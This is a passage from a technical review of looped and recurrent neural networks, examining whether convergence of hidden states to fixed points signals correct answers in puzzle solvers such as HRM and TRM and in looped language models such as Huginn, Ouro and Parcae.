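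Such networks can be wrong at late positions just because the run ended too soon. On 32 rearrangements of four objects, one group got 38% of positions right after 4 updates and 97% after 16. But accuracy fell to 78% after 48 updates, so even a single network can find the right answers and then lose some of them.

The researchers then tested which measurements at input lengths seen in training predict accuracy on longer inputs, using 16 networks for each of three tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating the better half of the networks from the worse half. The five-object task uses only half of the possible rearrangements.

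| Measurement at familiar lengths | Four objects | Five objects | Prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved from left to right within the usual number of updates | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Path independence | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of successive states | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Measuring the computation before it converges has a clear lead in the first row, but it requires the correct answers, and the other two measures do not. It also partly measures whether a network learned the task at all. Only 8 of the 22 networks trained from scratch on the five-object task learned it, and a network that fails at familiar lengths is unlikely to succeed at longer ones. This makes the perfect score for that task less impressive.

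The 0.03 in the last row means that similarity was highly informative but in the wrong direction, since the five-object networks whose states changed least between updates were nearly always the worse ones. Zhang and colleagues think these networks had collapsed while the better ones were still computing. Networks with higher path independence also tended to be worse on this task, although Anil and colleagues had found that path independence tracked accuracy across their networks.

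### Keeping an answer and finding one

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Viakhirev and colleagues found that settling predicts whether an answer survives further updates. Zhang and colleagues found that measurements of the settled state did not reveal whether a network had learned a procedure that works on longer inputs. Viakhirev and colleagues deliberately kept input size fixed in their main tests. When they tried larger graphs, networks that were competent at familiar sizes solved none of them. The researchers attribute success on larger inputs to a property separate from settling.

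*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates finding an answer from keeping it. The networks read the rules of a small machine and a sequence of 32 inputs, then reported the machine's state and output. Networks trained to give only the last answer, at update 32, were always right at that point but kept only 22% of those answers at update 64. When training graded one randomly chosen position per example, the networks kept 99.8%.

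Networks that retained more of their answers were not more accurate on longer sequences. With 64 inputs and 96 updates, the networks that had kept 99.8% of their answers were right 82.7% of the time. Networks trained with a varying number of updates had kept slightly less, 97.9%, but were right 93.0% of the time. These are averages over three networks of each kind, so the ranking could change with more networks.

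Settling doesn't show that a network is accurate, and equally accurate networks can settle differently. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained 15 small networks to decide whether a signal was positive or negative, and all had perfect accuracy. As Kim strengthened the signal, the fixed point for the wrong decision disappeared in some networks and remained in others. In one type, it became unstable and nearby states kept moving around it. The random starting weights largely determined which type a network became.

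### From networks to single answers

Knowing that a network settles does not identify which of its answers are right. Viakhirev and colleagues' Sudoku design solved 34% of the puzzles at the first unseen level and kept its solutions as it continued to run. Its settling is good reason to expect its answers to last, but about two thirds of its answers at that level were wrong.

Viakhirev and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a single answer was right from five features of the run that produced it, including how much the steps shrank, how far the state travelled and how many dimensions its path occupied. When tested on networks it had not seen in training, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 on Sudoku, 0.91 on reachability and 0.98 on Sudokus of different sizes. Correct runs tended to settle more and take shorter paths.

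The classifier behind these scores combines several features and learned from labelled answers, so the scores do not measure settling alone. The paper also gives only one score per task, so part of the separation may just reflect how difficult the problems are.

In settling networks, right and wrong answers differed clearly in path length and in how much the steps shrank, but in marginal networks the typical difference was close to zero. Whether a network settles is therefore a reasonable first check before using its convergence as a confidence signal, but the signal still has to be tested on that network's own right and wrong answers.

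## Wrong fixed points inside the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers have to follow a network's individual runs to find out how it settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu did this for HRM, the two-module puzzle solver, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). They found that HRM sometimes reaches a correct answer and then moves away from it, and that it sometimes stays at a wrong one.

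### Segments and the one-step gradient

HRM runs in segments. In each segment, the fast module updates four times and the slow module twice, and the output layer then decodes the slow module's state into a full grid. The next segment starts from the previous one's final state, and a run has at most 16 segments. Ren and Liu treat a whole segment as one update, F, so a run is the loop z(i+1) = F(z(i); x).

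Training compares the grid after every segment with the correct solution. Adjusting the weights requires the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the result. Computing the gradient exactly requires tracing back through every update, so memory use grows with the length of the run. Wang and colleagues avoided this with a one-step gradient, which covers only the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as constant.

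They justify the shortcut with the mathematics of DEQs. At a fixed point, z = F(z; x). Changing the weights θ moves this point directly, by changing F, and also indirectly, because F then acts on a state that has itself moved. Differentiating both sides gives

∂z/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J describes how F responds to small changes in the state and I is the identity matrix. The one-step gradient leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which does little harm if J is small. For F(z) = 0.5z + θ, the fixed point is 2θ, so the true gradient is 2 and the one-step gradient is 1. For F(z) = 0.9z + θ, the true gradient is 10 and the one-step gradient is still 1.

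The derivation also assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, so F should leave a solved state unchanged. Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that each segment makes only four module updates before the two that the gradient covers, which is too few to expect the state to reach a fixed point. In TRM, replacing the one-step gradient with one that covers a full cycle of updates raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%.

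### Correct answers that do not last

Ren and Liu made easy Sudokus by blanking one row or a single cell of a complete grid. HRM's answers were stable on hard Sudokus, but only about 75% of the time on these easy ones. On one puzzle with a blank row, HRM's grid was right for the first two segments and then became wrong. In rarer cases, HRM never solved a puzzle with just one blank cell. This can happen because the output layer rewrites all 81 cells, and nothing forces it to copy the given digits.

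A solved state therefore need not be a fixed point, even in a model whose training assumes it is. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training puzzles, which are all extremely hard. Nearly finished grids appear in training only when the model's earlier segments produce them, which happens mostly late in training.

Adding one easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in, removed the failures on simple puzzles and stopped later segments from spoiling correct answers. It also raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. Better retention can't explain that gain, since HRM was already keeping its solutions to those puzzles. The easier copies may have taught it to finish partly solved grids, or they may just have added variety to a small training set.

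### Runs that settle on a wrong grid

Ren and Liu plotted the hidden states of individual runs along the two directions of greatest variation and found four kinds of trajectory. The last column of this table adds what a rule that accepts answers with small residuals would do in each case.

| Kind of run | What the state does | Final answer | Effect of trusting a small residual |
|---|---|---|---|
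| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in a few segments and stays | Right | Accepts a right answer |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point, then jumps to the solution | Right | May stop too early, on a wrong answer |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong | Rejects a wrong answer |
| Non-trivial failure | Converges to a wrong fixed point | Wrong | Accepts a wrong answer |

Averaged over the test puzzles, the model's loss falls smoothly from segment to segment, which hides the jumps on individual puzzles. On a single puzzle, the loss typically drops to a moderate level, stays flat for many segments, and then falls to zero almost at once. If ten puzzles each jump at a different segment, their average loss declines in ten even steps.

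For one puzzle in the non-trivial success category, Ren and Liu started the model from many points on the plotted plane and found two attractors, one right and one wrong, with a clear boundary between them. Runs that started nearer the right attractor solved the puzzle in one or two segments, while those that started nearer the wrong one stayed there for many segments, and some never left. This resembles the two basins of tanh(2z), except that some runs escape the wrong attractor.

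The escapes suggest that some of these points are not attractors. HRM's updates are deterministic, so a state that entered the basin of a stable fixed point would never leave. A run that escapes must have been moving slowly through the region, perhaps past an unstable fixed point. The plot is also a two-dimensional slice through a state of roughly 41,000 numbers, so runs may escape in a direction it doesn't show.

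Ren and Liu don't count how many runs fall into each group. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) provides some evidence from 200 Sudoku runs of the released model, of which 93 succeeded and 107 failed. In the successful runs, the average step size fell from about 3.0 to 0.09. The failed runs stayed widely scattered and kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang present this as a quantitative counterpart to spurious attractors, but oscillation fits the trivial failures better. Most of HRM's Sudoku errors may therefore come with large residuals, although a group average can hide a minority of settled runs.

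*Resample the Answer* (2026) gives an upper bound on that minority for recursive solvers that, like TRM, keep separate states for the current answer and intermediate work. Running them for longer recovered 73.8% of their failures on Sudoku-Extreme, so at most 26.2% were trapped. On a second puzzle benchmark, PPBench, longer runs recovered only 15.6%, so as many as 84.4% could have been trapped. Convergence may therefore be a less reliable signal on other puzzles than Sudoku results suggest.

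The same experiments suggest that the answer state keeps the model at the wrong fixed point. Resampling it removed 56.8% of the Sudoku failures that remained after longer runs, while changing only the working state removed at most 1.8%.

In HRM, the slow module's state holds the current answer. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it at the fifth segment with the state from a different puzzle, the share of correct cells fell by 60.6 points from 78.3%. The output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some given digits. Setting the state to zero in the first segment lowered the share by only 6.8 points. The model evidently recovers more easily from an empty state than from a coherent answer to the wrong puzzle, as one would expect if such answers tend to keep the state from changing.

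### Counting rule conflicts

Ren and Liu suggest that wrong attractors are grids with few rule violations. Their conflict count, E, adds up the surplus digits in every row, column and box:

E = sum of max(count − 1, 0)

Here "count" is the number of times a digit appears in a row, column or box, and the sum covers every digit in every one of them. A digit that appears twice in a row adds 1, and one that appears three times adds 2. These 4 × 4 grids, with 2 × 2 boxes, show how it works:

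| | Solution | Two digits swapped | One of the two corrected | Another legal grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 | 1 1 3 4 | 2 1 3 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 2 1 4 3 | 1 2 4 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 3 2 1 |
| Conflicts | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Swapping the first two digits of the solution puts two 2s in the first column and two 1s in the second, so E is 2. Correcting only the top-left cell fixes the first column but puts two 1s in the top row and two in the top-left box, so E rises to 3. Every other single-cell change also raises E. A method that accepted only single-cell improvements would be stuck there, two cells away from the solution.

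The wrong attractor that Ren and Liu examined is at a similar shallow local minimum of the conflict count. Along the straight line from it to the right attractor, the count rises slightly before it falls to zero. They don't claim that HRM minimises this count. The local minimum is a plausible explanation for why HRM gets stuck, but it isn't established, because HRM can change many cells at once and they mapped the count for only one puzzle.

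The count is an external check that catches errors the residual misses. A network could settle on the swapped grid with a residual of zero, but the two conflicts would still show that the grid is wrong. The count can also miss errors. The last grid in the table breaks no rule, but it is wrong if the puzzle gave a 1 in the top-left corner.

The wrong grid with a residual of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* has no conflicts but alters a given, so counting conflicts alone would not reveal the error. Restoring the given creates a conflict. A full check therefore also has to compare the givens with the original puzzle. Each of these Sudokus has one solution, so a grid that passes both tests is correct.

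The check works because the rules of Sudoku completely define a right answer. Nobody can devise a similar count for a medical diagnosis or a book summary.

A model's hidden state might indicate whether its answer is wrong. Rodrigues and Kang trained probes that detected repeated digits from HRM's hidden state with about 88% accuracy. Probes for whether a cell was correct reached only about 83%, and HRM fills in roughly 80% of cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would score nearly as well. Removing the directions the probes found changed HRM's answers no more than removing random directions did. The state contains some information about repeated digits, but there is little sign that HRM uses those directions.

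### Relabelled puzzles, neighbouring checkpoints and votes

Ren and Liu tried to free trapped runs by disturbing the hidden state directly, but this usually made the model unstable. Varying the puzzle or the weights worked better. Swapping digits throughout a Sudoku, such as all the 1s and 5s, gives an equivalent puzzle whose solution is easy to convert back. HRM represents each digit separately, so it processes the relabelled puzzle as a new input. Ren and Liu made nine such versions of each puzzle and also used ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved about 1,000 training steps apart.

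The final answer is a majority vote among the runs that HRM's learned halting unit stopped within the segment limit. Ren and Liu call the full combination Augmented HRM.

| Runs in the vote | Ordinary training | Training with easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

These gains mean that different runs often gave different results on the same puzzle. With ordinary training, at least 30% of the test set consisted of puzzles that a single run got wrong or left unfinished but the full vote solved. Disagreement between runs would have flagged many of those errors. It may also reveal errors that a restart would miss, because relabelling or changing the weights can alter the attractors, while a restart keeps them the same.

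However, the accuracy of the vote doesn't measure how well disagreement between runs signals an error. To measure that, we would also need to know how often the runs disagreed when the first answer was right and how often they all agreed on a wrong one, which Ren and Liu don't report.

The halting unit may also explain much of the vote's accuracy. It was trained on correctness labels, and the corresponding unit in TRM can separate right answers from wrong ones sharply. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), that unit's score ended near +6 on correct runs and near −6 on wrong ones, across 100 PPBench puzzles. Suppose that ten independent runs each have a 30% chance of halting on the right answer and never halt on a wrong one. Then 97% of puzzles get at least one halted run, and a vote among the halted runs is always right on those puzzles, even though most runs fail. A vote over all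 runs, halted or not, would show how much agreement contributes by itself.

### Is the model guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour is closer to guessing than to reasoning. They argue that most segments between the start and the final jump make no visible progress, and that extra attempts shouldn't make so much difference if a model reasons its way to a solution.

The second argument is weak because a solver that follows strict rules for improving a grid can still get stuck in a local minimum, and would also benefit from several attempts. Gains from repeated attempts are evidence of several basins, regardless of how the solver behaves within each one.

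The first argument depends on what counts as progress. The hidden state could accumulate useful information while the decoded grid stays wrong, just as a person can rule out many digits before filling in a cell. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution step by step. When they froze the slow module's state from early in the run, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 points, and freezing it later caused a smaller drop. Copying a later state into an early segment helped by up to 0.8 points. But these are averages over 1,000 puzzles, and sudden jumps at different segments in different puzzles would produce the same pattern, so the results don't rule out Ren and Liu's account.

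Wang and colleagues had tentatively offered a third description, likening HRM's Sudoku solving to a depth-first search, which tries a possibility and backtracks when it fails. They based this on the grids that HRM decodes at intermediate steps in a few examples.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) gives a reason to expect jumps that doesn't depend on guessing. It compares HRM to a consistency model, an image generator that learns to turn a noisy picture into a clean one in very few steps. HRM is likewise trained to go straight from its current state to the final answer in every segment. Ge and colleagues found that a well-trained HRM could solve some Sudokus in two to four steps. On this account, HRM jumps because it learned to, but that doesn't explain why some runs take so long to jump.

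Accuracy was highest when HRM ran for its full number of steps instead of stopping when its halting unit signaled. This fits the late jumps, since a run that stops on the plateau ends before it can solve the puzzle. A version without the slow module performed about as well as the original, so the two-module design is probably not essential to HRM's performance.

Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) approach the problem through training in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They argue that a solved state should be a stable equilibrium, because a run may reach it early and must then stay there through later segments. They add a penalty on movement at the end of each segment, noise, and a term that pushes the states of different puzzles apart. Their model, which has 5 million parameters, solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles.

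That result doesn't show that removing wrong fixed points was the cause. In the closest comparison, adding the movement penalty raised accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.9%. The penalty also applies whether or not the state decodes to the correct grid, so by itself it would reward settling on a wrong one. A further stability term checks only an average over directions. An update that multiplies differences by 1.5 in one direction and by 0 in another passes because the average is 0.75, even though the state is unstable in the first direction. Testing Es'kin and Smorkalov's explanation would require measuring how many wrong fixed points remain, which they don't do. The Fixed-Point Forcing method in *Flow Reasoning Models* is better evidence that training can make settled errors rare.

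On hard Sudokus, HRM's success depends heavily on which basin a run enters, and the model has no reliable mechanism for detecting a wrong basin and leaving it. The term "guessing" is therefore broader than the finding it describes.

### What carries over to mazes

Ren and Liu repeated parts of their study on Maze-Hard. The long plateaus almost disappeared, because successful runs nearly always found the path in the first few segments. Wrong attractors still occurred but were rarer, and most failures came from answers that didn't stay stable.

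Other measurements show the same timing. In Rodrigues and Kang's test of HRM, the share of mazes with a valid path rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) also finds early changes on mazes and longer refinement on Sudoku, in both HRM and TRM.

Voting also helped on mazes, but here checkpoints were the better source of variety. Using ten checkpoints raised HRM's accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%. Swapping the start and the goal, the maze equivalent of relabelling, raised it only to 76.7%. Swapping gives just one extra version of each maze, so a vote between the two can't settle a disagreement. Combining both methods raised accuracy to 93.3%.

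Some of HRM's maze failures are probably valid paths missing from the answer key, as *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) found with TRM. HRM drew a valid path in about 93% of mazes but matched the key in only 74.5%, though some of those valid paths may have been longer than necessary. An HRM run that switches between two equally short paths would look unstable, and it would be marked wrong whenever it ended on the path missing from the key. Ren and Liu scored only exact matches, so we can't tell from their results which runs did this and which found a correct path and then lost it.

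## Measurements of pretrained looped language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on puzzles with one right answer. A looped language model runs its loop on every token, and several continuations may be acceptable. Researchers have measured in some detail how the states of these models settle, but they have seldom tested whether an answer is more likely to be right when the state has settled.

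### Three models and their stopping rules

The measurements mainly concern Huginn, Ouro and Parcae, which Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026) compare in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*. The Parcae models have 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Like Huginn, they have separate layers before and after the loop and were trained with a random number of loops. Huginn and Parcae also receive the text again on every loop, whereas Ouro receives it only at the start.

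Parcae usually runs for eight loops, the average number used in training. Ouro stops once the halting probabilities from its learned gate add up to a threshold. Only Huginn's stopping rule measures convergence, by comparing the model's predictions at successive loops.

### Which models settle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models on 256 grade-school maths problems and compared the state after each loop with the state after loop 128. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop quickly came close to their loop-128 states, while Ouro kept drifting. The evidence for convergence is that the distance drops early, since even a drifting run is at distance zero at loop 128.

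The loop contains several layers, and Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole loop reaches a fixed point, each layer reaches its own. Suppose the first layer turns z into z/2 + 3 and the second halves the result. Starting from 2, the first layer gives 4 and the second gives 2 again. Each layer's output is the same on every loop, but the two outputs always differ by 2. A residual therefore has to compare the output of the same layer on successive loops.

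Another way to test for convergence is to use the last loop's cache in place of the caches from earlier loops. When a transformer processes a token, it looks up earlier tokens through cached vectors called keys and values, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for every loop. If the states have converged, the last loop's set should be able to replace the others. Prairie and colleagues tried this and scored the models on 22 language tasks.

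| Model | Loops in training | Movement between loops | Score with separate caches | Score with the last loop's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5B | Random, 32 on average | Shrinks | 41.0 | 40.5 |
| Parcae, 370M | Random, 8 on average | Shrinks | 20.5 | 19.9 |
| Parcae, 1.3B | Random, 8 on average | Shrinks, more slowly | 28.8 | 21.4 |
| Ouro, 1.4B | At most 4 | Keeps drifting | 54.6 | 25.2 |

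With separate caches, Ouro has the highest score in the table, although its states don't converge. Ouro differs from Huginn in training data as well as design, so its score isn't evidence that the lack of convergence helps.

The larger Parcae model fails the test for a different reason. With shared caches, its perplexity on validation text rose from 10.8 to about 17,000. Prairie and colleagues traced the fault to a single layer on the first loop and attributed the damage to convergence on a wrong fixed point. This shows that a language model can settle on a wrong state, but the researchers caused the error by altering the computation, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

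### What makes a model settle

Blayney and colleagues looked for the cause in untrained 12-layer networks. Feeding the text back in on every loop allowed stable fixed points with most kinds of normalisation, but not with the kind Ouro uses. Every version that received the text only at the start was unstable. One unstable version appeared to converge when they measured only the direction of its state, because the state kept growing and so each step turned it less.

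Relative step size can mislead in the same way. A state that grows by one unit per loop has a relative step of about 3% after 32 loops and 1% after 100, even though every step is the same size. Huginn normalises its state, which prevents this kind of growth.

Whether the states converge also depends on how the model is trained. Prairie and colleagues trained Parcae-style models at four sizes, with either a random or a fixed number of loops. The states converged only in the models trained with a random number. At the largest size, the two versions predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 12.33 and 12.32.

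*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in favour of fixed depth. A 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 50.6% of grade-school maths problems when trained with exactly five loops, and 44.1% when trained with a random number that averaged five. Sharing caches cut the fixed-depth model's score to 21.2%, so its states had not settled well enough for the last loop to stand in for the others. Comparisons between whole models therefore give no reason to treat convergence as a sign of accuracy.

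### Tokens that settle early and late

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained a small looped model on educational web pages, with an average of eight loops. Logan counted a token as still moving if the KL divergence between its predictions at successive loops was above 0.001. The median token had settled by about loop 6. A third of tokens were still moving at loop 7, a tenth at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16.

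Spaces settled earliest and content words latest. Content words are usually harder to predict, so settling time may partly track difficulty. Testing whether it also tracks correctness would require comparing right and wrong predictions for the same type of token.

The loop at which tokens settle also depends on training. Logan's main model stopped improving at about eight loops, the average number used in its training, and a smaller model trained with an average of four stopped improving at about four. A settling time of six loops is therefore hard to interpret without the settling times of other tokens in the same model.

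Logan then used convergence to decide when to stop looping on each token. This matched the prediction loss of running eight loops on every token, while using an average of 4.94. A classifier trained to predict whether a token's top prediction would still change needed 7.99 loops to do as well. Both results come from one model trained once. As in other early-exit tests, the saving in loops is evidence only about when an answer is final.

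What counts as settled depends heavily on the threshold. Huang, Shi and colleagues used a 2% limit on relative step size when they found that settling time is only weakly related to a token's position. In a much stricter test on two small Huginn-style models, they required the change to stay below one part in 100,000 for eight loops and then pass further checks. About a third of 304 passages failed this test within the limit of 1,024 loops. In the rest, the text before the last token typically needed 114 loops in one model and about 150 in the other. Those models were trained with about five loops, so the states they use in practice are usually far from an exact fixed point.

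### The disagreement about Huginn

Viakhirev and colleagues concluded that Huginn doesn't settle. They recorded 2,585 token trajectories across seven kinds of task, and none settled. The Lyapunov exponent was almost exactly zero, so differences between nearby states changed by a factor of 1.000 ± 0.003 per loop.

An exponent of zero doesn't rule out convergence. An update that returns every state unchanged has an exponent of zero and no residual, and a run that moves before it settles can also have an exponent of zero. Under f(a, b) = (0.5a, b), every run converges because each update halves a and leaves b unchanged. The exponent is still zero, because the difference in b between two runs never shrinks or grows.

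Steps that shrink very slowly can also produce an exponent of zero, but only in the long run. For example, the map z + e^(−z) has no fixed point, but its steps shrink towards zero. Starting from z = 1, differences shrink by an average factor of about 0.92 per update over the first 32 updates, so Viakhirev and colleagues would have classed that run as settling. Slow steps of this kind could have produced their factor of 1.000 only if the runs were far longer.

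Neither example resolves the disagreement, because Viakhirev and colleagues don't base their conclusion on the exponent. They accept that normalisation would push it towards zero whatever the network computes. Their main evidence is that the state kept moving after the answer had stopped changing, and its steps did not shrink. This conflicts with the measurements of Prairie and colleagues, who ran the released Huginn on 1,000 web texts and found that the average relative step falls over 32 loops. Since Huginn normalises its state, the relative step can hardly fall unless the absolute step falls too.

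The two groups used different texts, and Huginn's state may keep moving on short procedural prompts but not on web pages. An average can also fall while a minority of tokens keep orbiting, as Geiping and colleagues saw, though this would not explain why none of the 2,585 trajectories slowed. The two groups may also have recorded the state at different points in the loop. Comparing one layer with the next would show constant movement even at a fixed point, as in the two-layer example. Nobody has published a test of these explanations on the same tokens.

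For now, the evidence that most of Huginn's states slow down is stronger, because Blayney and colleagues also found this on maths problems, using a different measure. But the strict test on smaller models suggests that the states often don't come close enough to a fixed point within 32 loops for the contraction bounds to be useful.

### Answers that freeze before the state does

Viakhirev and colleagues found that Huginn's answer typically stopped changing early, even though its state kept moving. Luo and Yu (2026) explain in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* how this can happen on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores every option.

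Suppose options A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 0 partway through a run, and final scores of 9, 3 and 7. C's score rises by 7 points, far more than A's earlier lead of 2 over B. A still wins, because C gains only 3 points on A after trailing by 5, and B's score doesn't change. A test based only on the size of the changes could not have ruled out a change of answer.

Luo and Yu distinguish three reasons why such a test is too cautious. All the scores may rise or fall together, the leader may be pulling away, or the option that gains most may be too far behind to catch up. They measured these effects in Huginn and Ouro on 32 questions each from the ARC-Challenge and MMLU benchmarks. After they removed the movement shared by all options, accounting for the other two effects let the test identify the answer as final earlier, by 22% to 34% of the whole run.

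The test needs the final scores, so a model can't use it to decide when to stop. It also compares each intermediate answer with the model's final answer rather than the correct one. It does show that a large change in the output scores can be weak evidence that an answer will change.

### More loops and the same wrong answer

Huginn's clearest failure is on a short task about carrying digits in addition, with a single-token answer. Accuracy rose from 0.31 after 4 loops to 0.69 after 8, then fell to 0.00 at 32 loops and beyond. Viakhirev and colleagues found that every input ended on the same wrong token, so checking only that the answer had stopped changing would have missed all these errors.

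On other tasks, accuracy collapsed at other depths. Huginn copied digits best after 2 loops and failed completely from 4 loops on, but it needed 24 loops to do best at finding a digit by its position. On the carry task, stopping when the answer stopped changing gave an accuracy of 0.56, while the best fixed number of loops gave 0.74. Viakhirev and colleagues could recover the peak accuracy by using 30 labelled examples to choose the number of loops, but they had to do this separately for each task.

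Prairie and colleagues obtained Huginn's normal benchmark scores with 32 loops, which is also the average depth of its training, so the carry results do not show that the model generally fails at that depth. The carry prompts were short and gave no worked examples, which may have made the model unusually fragile.

Even the score of 0.69 may overstate how much arithmetic the model did. Viakhirev and colleagues trained another version of Huginn directly on the carry task. It scored 0.84 and converged, with a step size of about 10⁻⁵, even though it gave the same answer to every problem.

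### A repair that needs no answer key

Viakhirev and colleagues repaired some of these failures without telling the model any correct answers. They left Huginn's weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights in the loop. For each training prompt, they ran the original model for 8 loops and saved its state at the answer position. They then ran the adapted model for a random number of loops between 16 and 128 and penalised the relative distance from the saved state:

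‖z(r) − z₀(8)‖ / ‖z₀(8)‖

z(r) is the adapted model's state after r loops, and z₀(8) is the original model's state after 8 loops. The training prompts covered only two tasks, finding the smallest digit and finding the first letter.

On digit copying, which was not a training task, accuracy after 128 loops rose from 0.00 to 1.00 in all ten training runs. On repeating letters, it rose from 0.00 to 0.51. On the carry task, it levelled off at about 0.60, but the answers hardly depended on the input, so the researchers count this as stability, not restored arithmetic.

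The repair can only preserve what the model had computed by loop 8. It pulls the state back to where it was then, whether that state gave a right or wrong answer, and no repaired model did better at any depth than the original at its best depth. The choice of training tasks also matters. Adding four counting tasks that the original model could barely do reduced accuracy on digit copying from 1.00 to 0.50. When the model was trained to find the smallest digit, its accuracy after many loops on the similar-looking task of finding the largest fell from 0.58 to below 0.10.

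A penalty on the size of the last step had helped the group's small puzzle networks, but it did not work for Huginn. Used alone, it made the model give a constant answer, which minimizes the penalty.

### When the first guess is nearly converged

The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* use convergence as their stopping rule. An ordinary transformer first proposes an output state, y(0). A smaller network then refines it with

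y(k+1) = g(y(k), y(0))

and a solver stops when the relative residual falls below a tolerance. The proposal y(0) goes into every update, so the fixed point can depend on the text. When the researchers used the proposal only as a starting point, just 12.4% of tokens converged, compared with 99.7% in the full design.

During training, the proposal moved towards the fixed point, even though the loss depended only on the final prediction. In the trained language models, quality peaked after one refinement step, and decoding the proposal with no refinement gave nearly the same results. Parcae, by contrast, kept improving until about its eighth loop.

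The number of steps now measures how far the proposal was from the model's own fixed point. If each update halves that distance and the solver stops at 0.001, a proposal at distance 1 needs ten updates, one at 0.01 needs four, and one within 0.001 needs none. A low count therefore doesn't show that the answer is right, because a wrong proposal close to a wrong fixed point also converges quickly.

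The step count might still carry some information in models whose proposals are not yet all close to the fixed point. A version with 60 million parameters took 8.4 steps on average, which leaves room for variation between tokens. But convergence alone reveals little about whether a prediction is correct. In the same version, 99.7% of tokens converged, yet many of the top predictions must have been wrong, because the model's perplexity of 34 means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 3% on a geometric average.

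The main experiments in *Solve the Loop* track the number of steps during training and compare quality at different numbers of steps. They don't compare step counts between right and wrong predictions.

### Tests against right and wrong answers

Viakhirev and colleagues recorded the loop at which each of Huginn's answers stopped changing, and compared right and wrong answers to questions of the same difficulty. The timing did not differ significantly between the two (p ≈ 0.9). It also did not track difficulty. As the numbers in the questions grew from one digit to four, the median answer stopped changing after 12, 12, 10 and 12 loops. On another task, accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.40 and then 0.23 as the problems became harder, but the timing stayed about the same.

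This is the most direct evidence against using settling time as a confidence signal in a pretrained looped model. But the tests used only 304 short prompts, so they could have missed a small difference. The researchers also measured when the answer settled rather than when the hidden state did, so the residual may still differ between right and wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in Huginn's latent states, and only small gains from raising the number of loops from 4 to 32. Du and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on Huginn's latent states to predict whether its answers are right. Such a classifier can use any information in the states, including the topic and difficulty of the question, so its success would not show that answers from settled states are more often correct.

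Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, faced the same problem with Ouro and measured how much difficulty might explain. Kirin tested a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro on synthetic logic questions and trained a probe on its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The probability the model assigned to its own tokens gave an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

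But on a second set of 1,164 questions, that probability did about as well as the probe once Kirin combined it with simple facts about each question. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text contained much of the same information. Kirin had too little data on grade-school maths and on another version of Ouro to tell whether the probe could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

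In a separate test, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. At an early layer, the probe chose correctly 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance. Information about answer quality thus became easier to read as Ouro looped. Blayney and colleagues had found that the states of a smaller Ouro model never converge, so a hidden state can evidently contain signs of a good answer while it is still changing.

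These measurements don't include an AUROC for the residual itself on answers from Huginn, Parcae or Ouro. Kirin's paired comparison could be used to measure one, with the residual replacing the probe. But a language model's answer usually spans many tokens, and Logan's results suggest that the average residual would partly reflect the mix of spaces and content words. A fair comparison would have to match token types as well as questions.

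## Tests of early exit based on agreement between layers

An ordinary network runs each of its layers once, so researchers can't run it longer to see whether its answer would change, but they can stop it sooner with an early-exit rule. Stopping early amounts to predicting that the remaining layers are unnecessary. If the rule depends on agreement between layers, or on small changes in the hidden state, how well it works is evidence of whether convergence means the answer is finished.

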